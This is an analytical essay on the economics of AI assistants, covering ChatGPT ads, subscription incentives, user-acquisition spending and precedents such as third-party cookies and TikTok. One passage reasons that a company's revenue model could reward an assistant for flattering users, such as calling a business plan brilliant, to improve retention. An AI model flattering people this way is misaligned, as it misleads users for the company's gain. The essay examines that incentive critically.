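OpenAI spent $8.4 billion in 2025 on inference, the computing that produces replies, and Sacra's company profile, *OpenAI* (2026), gives a projection of $14.1 billion for 2026. Epoch AI estimated that nearly half of the 2025 spending, about $4 billion, went to serving free users. It also estimated that OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after computing costs, was about 30% in late 2025, when 60% to 80% was typical for software companies.

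Under a flat subscription, extra use reduces profit. If a reply costs one cent, someone who pays $20 a month and asks for 500 replies leaves the company $15. Someone who asks for 1,500 leaves $5, and anyone who asks for more than 2,000 loses the company money. The company would rather solve a problem in one reply than in five. But it wouldn't want the subscriber to stop using the assistant altogether, because people eventually cancel things they don't use.

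However, what OpenAI charges subscribers depends partly on how much they use. Besides the $20 plan, it sells Pro plans with higher limits at $100, $200 and $500 a month, and businesses can buy extra credits when they use up what their subscription includes. A person who keeps hitting a limit may therefore become more profitable by upgrading.

Without ads, a company loses more money the longer a free user talks with its AI. It might still accept the loss in the hope that the person will subscribe, or because investors are watching the number of users. With ads, a longer conversation makes money only if it brings in more ad revenue than the extra replies cost.

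### Ads in ChatGPT

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, two days after Google had insisted it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Fortune (2026) reported that the ads would appear at the bottom of answers for Americans using the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. The test began in February. OpenAI showed ads only to adults and kept them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. It said it would not share conversations with advertisers, and that users could dismiss ads or turn personalization off.

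OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads and uses a language model to pick candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the model as interpreting what the user wants across several messages, before an auction. This separation guards against an advertiser buying a favorable answer, but it does not stop OpenAI from training the assistant to have more of the conversations in which ads sell.

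By late March, OpenAI's ad business had more than 600 advertisers and $100 million in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year). OpenAI told Babu (2026), in *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*, that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics". Annualized revenue was $1 billion by the end of August. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers. Annualized revenue then reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (November 30), according to remarks by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Part of the last increase was probably seasonal.

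Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's income, making up 4% to 6% of the total given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That total had not grown for two months, and ads may matter more to the company if its other sales stay flat. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) covered the slowdown, and OpenAI's response drew attention to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses.

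OpenAI also appears to have more ad space than advertisers want to buy. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the price of a thousand ad views had fallen from $60 to $25 in ten weeks. In August, advertising agencies complained that the ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Sacra notes that OpenAI reportedly signed agreements in November with the outside companies Magnite and PubMatic to help fill unused space.

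Forecasters are much less optimistic than OpenAI, which wants $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) projects that advertisers will spend $5.41 billion on chatbot ads in the United States in 2030. OpenAI's target covers the whole world, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. OpenAI will almost certainly miss its 2026 target too. If its monthly ad revenue never exceeded the annualized figures it announced during the year, the 2026 total would be below $1.5 billion.

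Elliott (2026), in *US AI Advertising Forecast 2026*, expects more than 80% of the year's AI advertising to appear next to AI content, such as the summaries above Google's search results, rather than inside a conversation. EMARKETER's *AI advertising booms as audiences and spending shift away from traditional search* puts 2026 spending at $26.42 billion for ads around AI search summaries and $0.96 billion for ads in chatbots. A company that sells ads beside a search summary has less to gain from a long chat. Epoch AI was more hopeful about chatbots. It estimated in January that ads could bring OpenAI between $2 billion and $15 billion a year even if it gained no more users.

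### Does a longer conversation pay for itself?

At $25 per thousand views, one ad view brings in 2.5 cents. OpenAI doesn't publish what a reply costs to produce, but the prices it charges developers give a rough idea. It bills them by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. At the October 2026 prices Sacra lists, a reply for which the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 would cost a developer 0.7 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol, a fairly capable model, and 0.035 cents on the smaller GPT-6 Luna. One ad view would pay for three or four replies from Sol, or about 70 from Luna.

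So the cost of a reply doesn't rule out long ad-funded conversations, at least with a small model, and that cost has been falling fast. GPT-5.6 Luna launched at ten times GPT-6 Luna's price for input text and twelve times its price for output text. The savings are somewhat smaller in a long conversation, because the model has to process the earlier messages each time it replies.

Yet ads probably don't cover the cost of free service. If free users still account for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending, they will cost it around $6 billion or $7 billion in 2026, at least twice what ads would bring in over a year, even at December's pace. Most replies carry no ad. In March, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026), fewer than 20% of eligible users saw an ad on a given day. While ad space goes unsold, an extra reply usually adds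 to OpenAI's costs but not its ad revenue. This is good evidence that ads gave OpenAI little reason to prolong conversations in 2026, but that could change if advertisers start competing for the space.

It also matters what advertisers pay for. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) states that most campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or on outcomes such as sales, so another half hour of chat earns nothing unless it leads the user toward something they might buy. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about being lonely may see no ads in those conversations, because OpenAI keeps ads away from mental health. But the same person may ask about mattresses the following week, and OpenAI will earn money from that only if they are still a user. Depending on the country and the user's settings, it can also use earlier conversations to choose the ad. That gives the company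 a reason to want people to come back and confide in the assistant, even if it has no reason to prolong any one conversation.

### What each revenue model rewards

| How the company earns money | What earns it more | What extra conversation does |
|---|---|---|
| Free service paid for by investors | More people who return | Costs money, but may raise the user count |
| Ads priced by view | More ads seen | Pays if the ads bring in more than the replies cost |
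| Ads priced by click or sale | More purchases | Pays only if it leads toward one |
| Flat subscription | More renewals | Costs money |
| Subscription with usage tiers | More renewals and upgrades | Pays if it moves the user to a higher tier |
| Price per token | More text read and written | Pays, unless the customer cuts back or leaves |
| Fee per finished task | More tasks finished | Costs money |

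Ads priced by view most clearly reward a company for holding users' attention. A flat subscription and a fee per finished task both encourage a company to get the job done in as few words as possible. The fee per task encourages this more strongly, because the company earns nothing until the job is done.

The note on Eternal September argues that charging purely by usage is the worst arrangement, since the company then profits only from heavy use. It recommends combining a fixed fee with a usage charge, so that a company can earn money from heavy users without designing everything around them. The criticism of usage pricing has some force, since a developer who pays OpenAI by the token will pay twice as much for an answer that is twice as long. But unlike a free user, that developer gets a bill and so has a reason to notice, and a business can compare what the same job costs on several models.

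Computing costs discourage flattery much less than they discourage long conversations. Calling someone's business plan brilliant takes no more computing than saying it will fail, and may take less, since criticism needs reasons. If the compliment makes the person more likely to renew, a company that sells flat subscriptions has as much reason to offer it as one that sells ads. In the example at the start, raising retention from 85% to 90% made each user worth 50% more, wherever the money came from. A company with flat subscriptions would profit most from users who feel attached to the assistant, ask it very little and never cancel.

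## Did subsidized growth set the design norms of earlier consumer technology?

Companies spent heavily to win users for web browsers, social media and ride-hailing, so these are closer precedents for AI assistants than the QWERTY keyboard, which became standard without anyone paying to recruit typists. The spending often helped determine which company led, but it explains much less about which designs spread.

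| Case | What companies subsidized | What became standard | Did the spending cause it? | Did the originator win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party cookies | Free browsers and paid distribution | Browsers accept the cookies by default | No, but it probably helped keep the default in place | No, Netscape lost to Microsoft |
| Full-screen recommended video | Advertising for TikTok | An endless feed of short videos chosen by software | Probably in part | Yes, alongside its imitators |
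| Stories | Almost nothing new | Posts that vanish after a day | No | No, Snapchat lost ground for years |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Nothing, on the inventors' part | Pages and videos that continue by themselves | No | There was no contest to win |
| Ride-hailing in China | Fares and drivers' pay | Ordering a car by phone | It sped up adoption | No, Uber sold its business to Didi |
| MoviePass | Cinema tickets | Cinema chains' own subscriptions, at higher prices | Perhaps in part | No, it closed in 2019 |

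### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser, which sends it back on later visits. Online shops use cookies to remember what is in a customer's basket. A third-party cookie comes from a site the person did not choose to visit. If a newspaper and a shoe shop both carry ads from the same ad network, the browser contacts that network from both pages. The network can set a cookie on the newspaper's page and read it on the shop's. It can then learn that someone who reads that newspaper is looking for boots.

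Netscape, whose Navigator was the leading browser of the mid-1990s, introduced cookies in September 1994. The following year, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group that writes technical standards for the internet, began work on a more precise cookie standard. Kristol, who led that work, recounts its history in *HTTP Cookies* (2001). In February 1996, his team concluded that third-party cookies were a considerable threat to privacy because users had no reason to know that their browsers were contacting another site.

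The standard, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), came out a year later as RFC 2109. It required browsers to refuse third-party cookies by default, though they could offer a setting to allow them. Lou Montulli worked for Netscape and had written the original specification for cookies, so the company must have known about the rule.

Ad networks had barely existed when the team started work, but by 1997 some depended on third-party cookies. Dwight Merriman of the ad network DoubleClick complained to the IETF that turning these cookies off by default was practically a ban, because 99% of people would see no reason to change the setting. Hedlund (1997), who had taken notes for the team, replied that the team had meant to rule them out for anyone who didn't expressly ask for them. Hedlund wrote that a person who gives one site a ZIP code and another an age would not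 expect either site to end up with both.

Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on. The IETF kept its rule in a revised standard in October 2000, but the two companies largely ignored that too. Merriman seems to have been right about defaults. Kristol cites a measurement in which users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views. Some of those users may not have minded the cookies, but others had probably never heard of them. Refusing every cookie was also impractical because most shopping sites needed them.

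### Who paid for the free browser

Kristol argues that the browser makers listened to the customers who paid them. Netscape and Microsoft were giving browsers away to win the market while selling software for running websites. The businesses that bought this software wanted advertising income, and the ad networks wanted to aim ads at particular people, which was easiest with third-party cookies. People who had paid nothing for their browser had much less influence. Kristol took part in the dispute and lost, and he doesn't quote any internal documents, but his explanation fits what the companies did. Netscape added a setting for refusing third-party cookies but left it off by default, so the obstacle wasn't technical.

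Microsoft gave up revenue and spent heavily to win users for Internet Explorer. It charged nothing for the browser from its release in July 1995, although Netscape was earning a significant part of its revenue from Navigator licenses. Microsoft spent about $100 million a year developing Internet Explorer and $30 million a year marketing it. It also paid the internet provider AOL a bounty for each subscriber who moved to software that included Internet Explorer, offered to cover what other providers owed Netscape, and gave computer makers discounts on Windows for promoting the browser.

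Microsoft used threats as well as money. When the computer maker Compaq removed the Internet Explorer icon from some of its machines, Microsoft threatened to end Compaq's Windows license, and Compaq put the icon back. Apple agreed in August 1997 to make Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers after Microsoft threatened to cancel the Mac version of Office.

Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from around 5% to 36%. Netscape tried to make up for its lost placement by distributing tens of millions of copies of Navigator, but gained relatively few new users because most people already had a browser that was good enough.

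Internet Explorer had also improved. Its first version was clearly worse than Navigator, but by the end of 1997 about as many reviewers preferred Internet Explorer as Navigator. In the US government's antitrust case over these tactics, Microsoft pointed to better technology and lower prices, and denied that it had prevented Netscape from reaching users. The trial judge accepted that quality and free distribution with Windows had contributed to the change in market share, but concluded that the change would have been much smaller without Microsoft's other efforts. This is fairly strong evidence that spending and default placement can decide which company leads.

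Netscape Navigator accepted third-party cookies before Internet Explorer existed, and both browsers accepted them while they competed, so the default would have been the same whichever won. But the contest may have prevented a change that experts had agreed on. Microsoft gave its browser away, which made it hard for anyone to make money from a browser's users, and Netscape stopped charging for Navigator in January 1998. After that, neither company had much income that depended on pleasing its browser's users.

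Delays also hurt the standard. Kristol's team had essentially finished it after seven months, but it was not published for another seven, and by then the ad networks had become common. The standard also had a technical fault, since the two browsers reacted differently to some of its new features. Fixing this took until 2000, when shops had already built their software around the old cookies. Arthur's advice to support a favored technology at the outset applies here, because the same rule would have met little opposition in 1995.

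This may be the best candidate for the kind of market failure that Liebowitz and Margolis say nobody has convincingly documented, since the better option was in a published standard. It is still disputable whether that option was better once all its drawbacks are counted. Ad networks could still have shown ads without third-party cookies, but less precisely aimed ads tend to earn less, and some free websites might have had to charge or close. In 1997, the harm was still hypothetical, and Kristol admitted that he knew of no privacy violation. Three years later, it emerged that DoubleClick, which was merging with a company that sold marketing data, had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge.

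### Safari reversed the default and Chrome kept it

Apple's Safari browser has restricted third-party cookies since its first version in 2003. According to WebKit, which develops Safari's underlying software, a third party could set a cookie only if it already had one from a direct visit. An ad network that people never visited directly therefore couldn't set cookies, but a social network could still recognize its members on other sites. In 2017, Apple added software that identifies likely trackers and limits their cookies. WebKit's *Intelligent Tracking Prevention* reported that some popular websites had more than 70 trackers.

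Safari began to block all third-party cookies by default in March 2020, though it already blocked most of them. WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More* called Safari the first mainstream browser to block them all and noted that Google had promised the same for Chrome by 2022. Daring Fireball's *Safari Now Has Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking* (2020) suggested that Google could do it much sooner if it wanted to.

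Safari is free as well, so giving a product away doesn't oblige a company to side with advertisers. Apple earned most of its money from people who bought its devices, and it could present privacy as a reason to buy one. (Google also paid Apple to be Safari's default search engine, but search ads depend mainly on what someone has just typed.)

Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, never phased out third-party cookies in Chrome. Fortune (2024) recounts the delays. Google first proposed a replacement for cookies called FLoC, which digital rights campaigners said would worsen discrimination and predatory targeting. It then dropped FLoC for a system in which Chrome would track users' interests and share them with advertisers. The UK's competition regulator objected to the plan as anticompetitive, and the deadline moved to late 2024 and then to 2025. In July 2024, Google announced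 that Chrome would keep third-party cookies.

Google still intended to give users a new choice about third-party cookies, but in April 2025 it announced that there would be no separate prompt (Chavez, 2025, *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*). Chrome would continue to block the cookies by default only in its private browsing mode. Six months later, Google retired most of the technologies it had built to replace them, citing low adoption (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).

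Google's wish to protect its advertising income may explain why it was slow to block the cookies. But it had less to lose from blocking them than smaller ad companies did, because it also learns a lot about people from its search engine and YouTube. This advantage was a large part of the regulator's concern. Most people still have the default that the IETF rejected in 1997, partly because the regulator was trying to protect competition.

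Safari's example also suggests that the lock-in was fairly weak. Nobody had to relearn anything, as a typist would with a new keyboard layout. Apple changed the setting in a software update, and websites adapted because they didn't want to lose iPhone visitors. Apple could do this because it had plenty of users and didn't depend on the advertisers who objected.

### TikTok and the full-screen feed

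TikTok is the clearest case of a company paying to put a design in front of people. The app opens on a video that fills the screen, and a swipe brings up the next one. Software picks the videos by learning what each person watches, so a newcomer doesn't have to follow anyone first. TikTok's owner, the Chinese company ByteDance, launched a similar app called Douyin in China in 2016. It then bought Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app popular with American teenagers, and merged it into TikTok in August 2018.

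ByteDance spent nearly $1 billion on advertising in 2018. Most of TikTok's early users stopped using it within a month of installing it. That is normal for an app, but ByteDance was paying to attract many people who didn't stay. It kept spending, and TikTok passed a billion monthly users in September 2021. That year, ByteDance spent $19.2 billion, nearly a third of its revenue, on selling and marketing across all its products, including Douyin.

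The advertising surely made TikTok grow faster. It may also have improved the product, because the software learns from everyone who uses it. Even someone who watched 50 videos and then deleted the app left data about which videos hold attention. Creators also had a reason to post where the audience was growing. The early users ByteDance paid for could therefore have made TikTok more attractive to later ones, which is necessary if a subsidy's effect is to last after the spending stops.

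It is much harder to say whether people would have taken to the format without the advertising. Vine, an earlier app for very short videos, became popular without a budget comparable to TikTok's, but its owner, Twitter, closed it within four years. Vine also relied more on people choosing whom to follow. Either difference could explain why it failed and TikTok didn't.

Rivals copied the format quickly. Instagram launched Reels in August 2020, and YouTube began testing Shorts in India the following month. They, too, subsidized the format. YouTube set up a $100 million fund for people who made Shorts, and Instagram's owner, Meta, promised creators $1 billion across its apps. That money helped fill the new feeds with videos, but the companies paid no license fee for the design itself.

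India is a useful test of whether the norm depended on TikTok. The government banned the app in June 2020, when it had around 200 million Indian users. ByteDance could no longer spend money to keep them, but Indians continued the behavior TikTok had popularized, swiping through short videos on Instagram, YouTube and several local apps.

Copying has limits, though. In July 2022, Instagram withdrew a test version that showed each post full-screen, after many users complained that the app had become too much like TikTok. It also temporarily recommended fewer posts from strangers. It kept Reels as one part of an app that still showed posts from people's friends.

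### Stories, infinite scroll and autoplay

Snapchat introduced Stories in October 2013. The feature plays a person's photos and videos one after another, and they disappear after 24 hours. In August 2016, Instagram launched a feature with the same name that worked almost the same way, and its chief executive, Kevin Systrom, openly credited Snapchat.

Instagram already had about 300 million daily users, and it put Stories at the top of their screens. By April 2017, 200 million people a day were using its version, more than used Snapchat at all. Growth in Snapchat's daily users slowed from 17% in the second quarter of 2016 to 3% in the fourth. The number began to fall in 2018, partly because of an unpopular redesign. Snapchat later recovered and passed 400 million daily users in 2023, but by then most people who used Stories used them on other apps.

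Instagram didn't have to buy users for Stories, because it could show the feature to its existing users. The $1 billion that Facebook paid for Instagram in 2012 could be counted as the cost of acquiring them, though Facebook paid it before Stories existed. If anything, Snapchat's success in attracting users helped Instagram by showing which design was worth copying.

Even good placement didn't get people to use Stories on platforms where they had no need for them. Twitter introduced its version, Fleets, in November 2020 and removed it in August 2021 because too few people were posting. LinkedIn dropped its version soon afterward.

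Infinite scroll spread without a campaign to promote it. The designer Aza Raskin devised it in 2006 so that people reading a long list would not have to click through to the next page. It suited social networks, which had an endless supply of posts and earned more when people saw more of them. Raskin has since said he regrets what it became. Autoplay spread in much the same way. Netflix began playing the next episode automatically in 2012, and YouTube made autoplay the default in 2015.

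A website could test either feature on a few users and see within days whether they stayed longer. Both features make a site more "moreish", in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, so they can raise measured use whether or not people benefit. Companies that had spent nothing on advertising had as much reason to adopt them as companies that had spent billions. Whether a company adopted these designs probably depended more on how it earned money than on how it had found its users.

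Acquisition spending could still have had an indirect effect by making companies more eager to adopt whatever holds attention, since longer visits are one way to recover what they paid for their users. But it doesn't explain why so many companies that hadn't paid for their users made the same choice.

### Uber in China and MoviePass

Uber entered China in earnest in 2014 and was soon in a price war with a local rival, Didi. Both companies charged passengers less than the cost of a ride and paid drivers bonuses on top of their fares. In early 2016, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said the company was losing more than $1 billion a year in China. That August, Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi.

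Uber's subsidies had brought in many passengers, but Didi offered subsidies too, and its backers included the internet giants Tencent and Alibaba. Passengers and drivers could also keep both apps on their phones and use whichever offered the better deal that day, a practice economists call multi-homing. Uber's subsidies therefore increased rides more than loyalty. Government policy also contributed to the outcome, as national rules in July 2016 legalized ride-hailing but banned fares below cost.

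Uber lost the Chinese market but received a stake of about 18% in a combined company reportedly worth $35 billion. On paper, the stake was worth roughly $6 billion, about three times what Uber had reportedly lost in China. A company may keep spending on subsidies past the point where it expects to win, because a rival may pay it to stop.

The contest between Uber and Didi had little effect on the design of ride-hailing apps in China. Both apps let people order a car on a map, watch it approach and rate the driver, so passengers who switched had almost nothing to learn. People in Chinese cities would have hailed cars in much the same way whichever company had won.

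MoviePass, an American subscription service for cinemagoers, shows more clearly what happens when people sign up only for the low price. In August 2017, it cut its price to $9.95 a month for up to one film a day. It paid cinemas full price for most tickets, and the average ticket cost about $9. The company therefore lost about $8 on a subscriber who saw two films in a month and about $26 on one who saw four.

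More than three million people had subscribed to MoviePass by June 2018. The following month, the company ran out of cash and borrowed money to keep buying tickets, and in August it began to limit subscribers to three films a month. By April 2019, only about 225,000 subscribers reportedly remained, and the service closed that September. Customers had nothing to keep them subscribed, since they could go to the same cinemas without MoviePass.

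Cinema subscriptions outlasted MoviePass. The AMC chain launched its own in June 2018, at $19.95 a month for three films a week, and Regal followed a year later. European chains had sold subscriptions long before, but MoviePass's three million customers showed American chains that people wanted them. The subsidy may have helped establish the product while ruining MoviePass.

### Survivorship bias

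Survivorship bias makes spending look more powerful than it is, because people tend to draw conclusions from companies that are still around, such as TikTok.

Suppose 100 companies launch apps. Eighty spend heavily on acquiring users and 20 spend very little, but one in ten succeeds in each group, so spending makes no difference to the success rate. Eight of the ten successful apps will still have spent heavily, and someone who looks only at those ten may conclude that spending is the key to success. To see the mistake, they would have to count the failures too, including the 72 apps that spent heavily, most of which hardly anyone remembers.

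Designs have the same problem. If a company spends heavily to promote a way of using a phone that nobody likes, no norm forms for anyone to explain later. Adding Uber and MoviePass to the list corrects this only a little, because people remember them for losing so much money. A fairer test would start with every consumer service that spent more than some fixed amount in a given year, then count how many kept their users after the spending fell and how many had designs that rivals copied. The few famous cases here can show that it is possible for subsidized growth to set design norms, but not how often this happens.

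### Did the winning designs serve users?

A design that spreads without subsidy may still be bad for the people who use it. They may use it more than they would like, or use it only because everyone else does. Economists have tested both possibilities for social media.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran the first experiment in 2020 and reported it in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and had them install an Android app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from that time over three weeks. Separately, they gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits on each app.

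A later summary, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* (2026), reports that people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while the payments lasted. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than people who had not received the offer, so the habit had weakened.

This is also a rare measurement of how much of a payment's effect lasts after the payment stops. About a fifth of the effect remained after six weeks, and it was still fading. People were paid to use something less, and paying them to use something more might work differently. But if habits form as gradually as they seem to have weakened here, a few weeks of subsidy would leave only a modest habit.

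The limits were evidence of a different problem, that people were using apps more than they wanted to. The limits were optional, but 89% of people who had the tool used them, and it cut their use by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they were happy with how much they used the apps.

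Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. In the initial survey, about 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

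The benefits of cutting back were small. The people who received payments reported slightly higher well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better, with no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs a person $4.62 every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of the annual benefit of a single platform to Americans range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. By these estimates, people use social media too much but are still better off with it than without it.

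The experiment didn't include TikTok, and short videos have since spread to most of the apps it did include. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and fewer people would probably have set them without that help. Because the researchers measured use of whole apps, the results don't show how many of the 48 minutes come from infinite scroll or autoplay and how many from other things, such as messages from friends. Allcott and colleagues call for research that separates features people would choose in advance from features they would rather do without. Courts and regulators that now have to judge addictive designs need to make the same distinction.

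The usual way to value an app in dollars is to ask how much someone would have to be paid to give it up. This assumes that giving it up leaves the person as well off as if the app didn't exist. But if their friends all keep using it, they will be left out of whatever happens there, and the payment has to make up for that too.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with college students, with real money at stake. They asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs, and how they would value a deactivation that covered everyone, themselves included. In the paper's 2023 draft, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed, but they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone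 to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

By the usual measure, four weeks of TikTok was worth $59 to these users, but compared with a campus where nobody had it, it was worth minus $28. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, because many active users would prefer that the product did not exist, yet each has a good reason to stay.

Arthur's model leaves out this kind of lock-in, in which each new user can also make life worse for people who don't join. That pressure makes the next person more likely to join, as a network effect does, so a company that pays for its first few million users could benefit from both. But only the network effect leaves people better off, and a company can't tell from its sign-ups which of the two is causing them.

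College students are probably unusually exposed to this kind of pressure, since they live among people their own age who use the same apps. Their answers are also about TikTok and Instagram as a whole, so a student who would pay $28 for a campus without TikTok may dislike the endless feed, or may be tired of having to keep up with what everyone else has seen.

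## What do AI companies pay for users, and do those users stay?

OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, up from $1.11 billion in 2024. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion over the same period, so sales and marketing went from 30% to 44% of revenue. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reported these figures from audited accounts, and people familiar with the company's finances confirmed them to the Financial Times.

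Very little of this money seems to have gone to advertisements. MediaRadar, which tracks advertising, found roughly $30 million of ads for ChatGPT in the year to October 2025, about half of 1% of OpenAI's sales and marketing spending for 2025. OpenAI's one-minute Super Bowl ad in February 2025 reportedly cost $14 million, which could be nearly half of that total. Trackers can miss foreign campaigns and payments to influencers, but MediaRadar would have to have missed more than $5 billion for ads to explain OpenAI's spending. Most of the money must have gone to other things, such as salespeople's pay, promotions and perhaps computing.

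### Where is the cost of free users?

It isn't clear where OpenAI records the cost of serving free users. Companies normally record what they spend on delivering their product as "cost of revenue", which for OpenAI was $7.5 billion in 2025. But OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference that year, so if both figures are right, at least $900 million of inference spending must be recorded elsewhere. The real amount is probably larger, because cost of revenue normally includes other expenses, such as payment fees. The spending recorded elsewhere was probably for free users, since they bring in almost no revenue.

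Some of the cost of running ChatGPT for free users may be in sales and marketing. Zitron reports that $527 million of OpenAI's sales and marketing costs came from Microsoft, its main supplier of computing. That could be the cost of running ChatGPT for some free users or of something else OpenAI bought from Microsoft, and it is well short of $900 million. The rest could be in research and development, which included $10.59 billion in charges from Microsoft, or in bills from other suppliers.

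How much OpenAI spends to gain and keep users depends on whether its sales and marketing figure already includes the cost of serving free users, which Epoch AI estimated at about $4 billion for 2025. The total is $5.73 billion if all of that cost is included and about $9.7 billion if none is. That is roughly $7 to $12 for each of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly that October. Part of this money went on selling to businesses, so the amount per ordinary user was lower.

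Discounts are even harder to find in a company's accounts. If OpenAI gives someone a free year of a paid plan, it records the computing as a cost somewhere, but not the subscription fee it gave up.

### Anthropic pays mostly for business customers

Anthropic disclosed its costs in October 2026, when it filed to go public. It spent $3.17 billion on "sales, marketing and partnerships" in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). A year earlier, it had spent $120 million in the same category.

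Most of the increase, $2.7 billion, was fees to channel partners, which are companies that sell Anthropic's models to their own customers, according to Haranas (2026) in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*. These fees had little to do with attracting people to the Claude app. Marketing and advertising rose by $273 million, mainly to support product launches. Without partner fees, the line item totals less than $500 million, or about 3% of revenue.

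The two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic lists all its staff costs separately, at $3.15 billion for the half-year, while OpenAI's sales and marketing figure presumably includes pay for its salespeople. Anthropic also reports all its computing costs on one line, so readers can't separate the cost of free users. That line covers more than serving customers, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

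AI companies can also buy growth by paying fees to partners instead of offering free service. A cloud company that sells Claude to a bank earns its fee when the bank spends money, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay to serve millions of people who may never bring in revenue. The bank usually chooses the assistant for its employees, so a charming manner should matter less.

Anthropic's business customers seem to have stayed, at least so far. Sacra puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier, including any who had since left, were now spending about nine times as much in total. But this doesn't show how many customers stayed, because the figure would be the same if nine in ten left and the tenth spent 90 times as much. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few big accounts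 could explain much of the figure.

### Free years in India

In July 2025, the Indian telecom company Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search service. The plan normally cost 17,000 rupees, or about $200. In October, Google and Reliance Jio, an Airtel rival, began giving Jio customers 18 months of Google's AI Pro plan, worth about $400. They started with people aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans and later included older customers. From November 4, OpenAI gave a year of its ChatGPT Go plan directly to anyone in India who signed up during a limited period. Go had cost 399 rupees a month, or about $4.50.

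The prices exaggerate what these companies gave up. Few Indians would have paid $400 for an AI subscription, so Google lost very little revenue by giving it away. Google's cost was the computing that people used, and many who claimed the plan probably used it only occasionally.

The companies need only a small share of these people to pay later. Suppose it costs $5 to serve one person for a free year, and 5% then subscribe to Go at $4.50 a month. The company has spent $5 ÷ 0.05 = $100 for each subscriber, which it would recover in just under two years, or longer once it has paid for the computing that subscribers use. If only 1% subscribe, each one costs $500 and the company will probably never get its money back. (The serving cost and the percentages are invented.)

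The offers also partly cancel each other out, since a student with a Jio phone could get both Google's plan and ChatGPT Go for free. As with Uber and Didi in China, subsidies do little to build loyalty when people can accept them from every company.

The first Airtel plans ran out in July 2026, and the first free one-year ChatGPT plans ran out in November. Jio's first customers have their plan until spring 2027, so it is too early to tell how many of them will pay to keep it.

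### Paying for a place on the phone

Companies also pay to put their assistants where people will come across them. In January 2025, Google began paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini on its phones. A Google executive testified in court that April that the contract ran for at least two years. Google pays Samsung a fixed monthly sum for each device and a share of the Gemini app's ad revenue. The amount is secret, but a government lawyer called it enormous.

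An AI company that pays to reach users through another company's app still needs that company's cooperation. In November 2025, Perplexity agreed to pay Snap $400 million in cash and shares over a year to answer questions inside Snapchat. Snapchat had nearly a billion monthly users, so the price was about 40 cents per potential user. By February 2026, the two companies still hadn't agreed on how to offer the feature widely, and Snap left the money out of its forecast.

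Apple's agreement with Google on Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, works the other way around. In January 2026, the companies announced that Google's Gemini models would become the basis for Apple's own models, including those behind a new Siri. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year, but it keeps the users, who still talk to Siri, and decides how Siri behaves.

That makes the deal weak evidence that Google is spreading its own way of building an assistant. Some of Gemini's dispositions may carry over into Siri, but Apple can train them away or switch suppliers later, and most iPhone owners wouldn't need to know.

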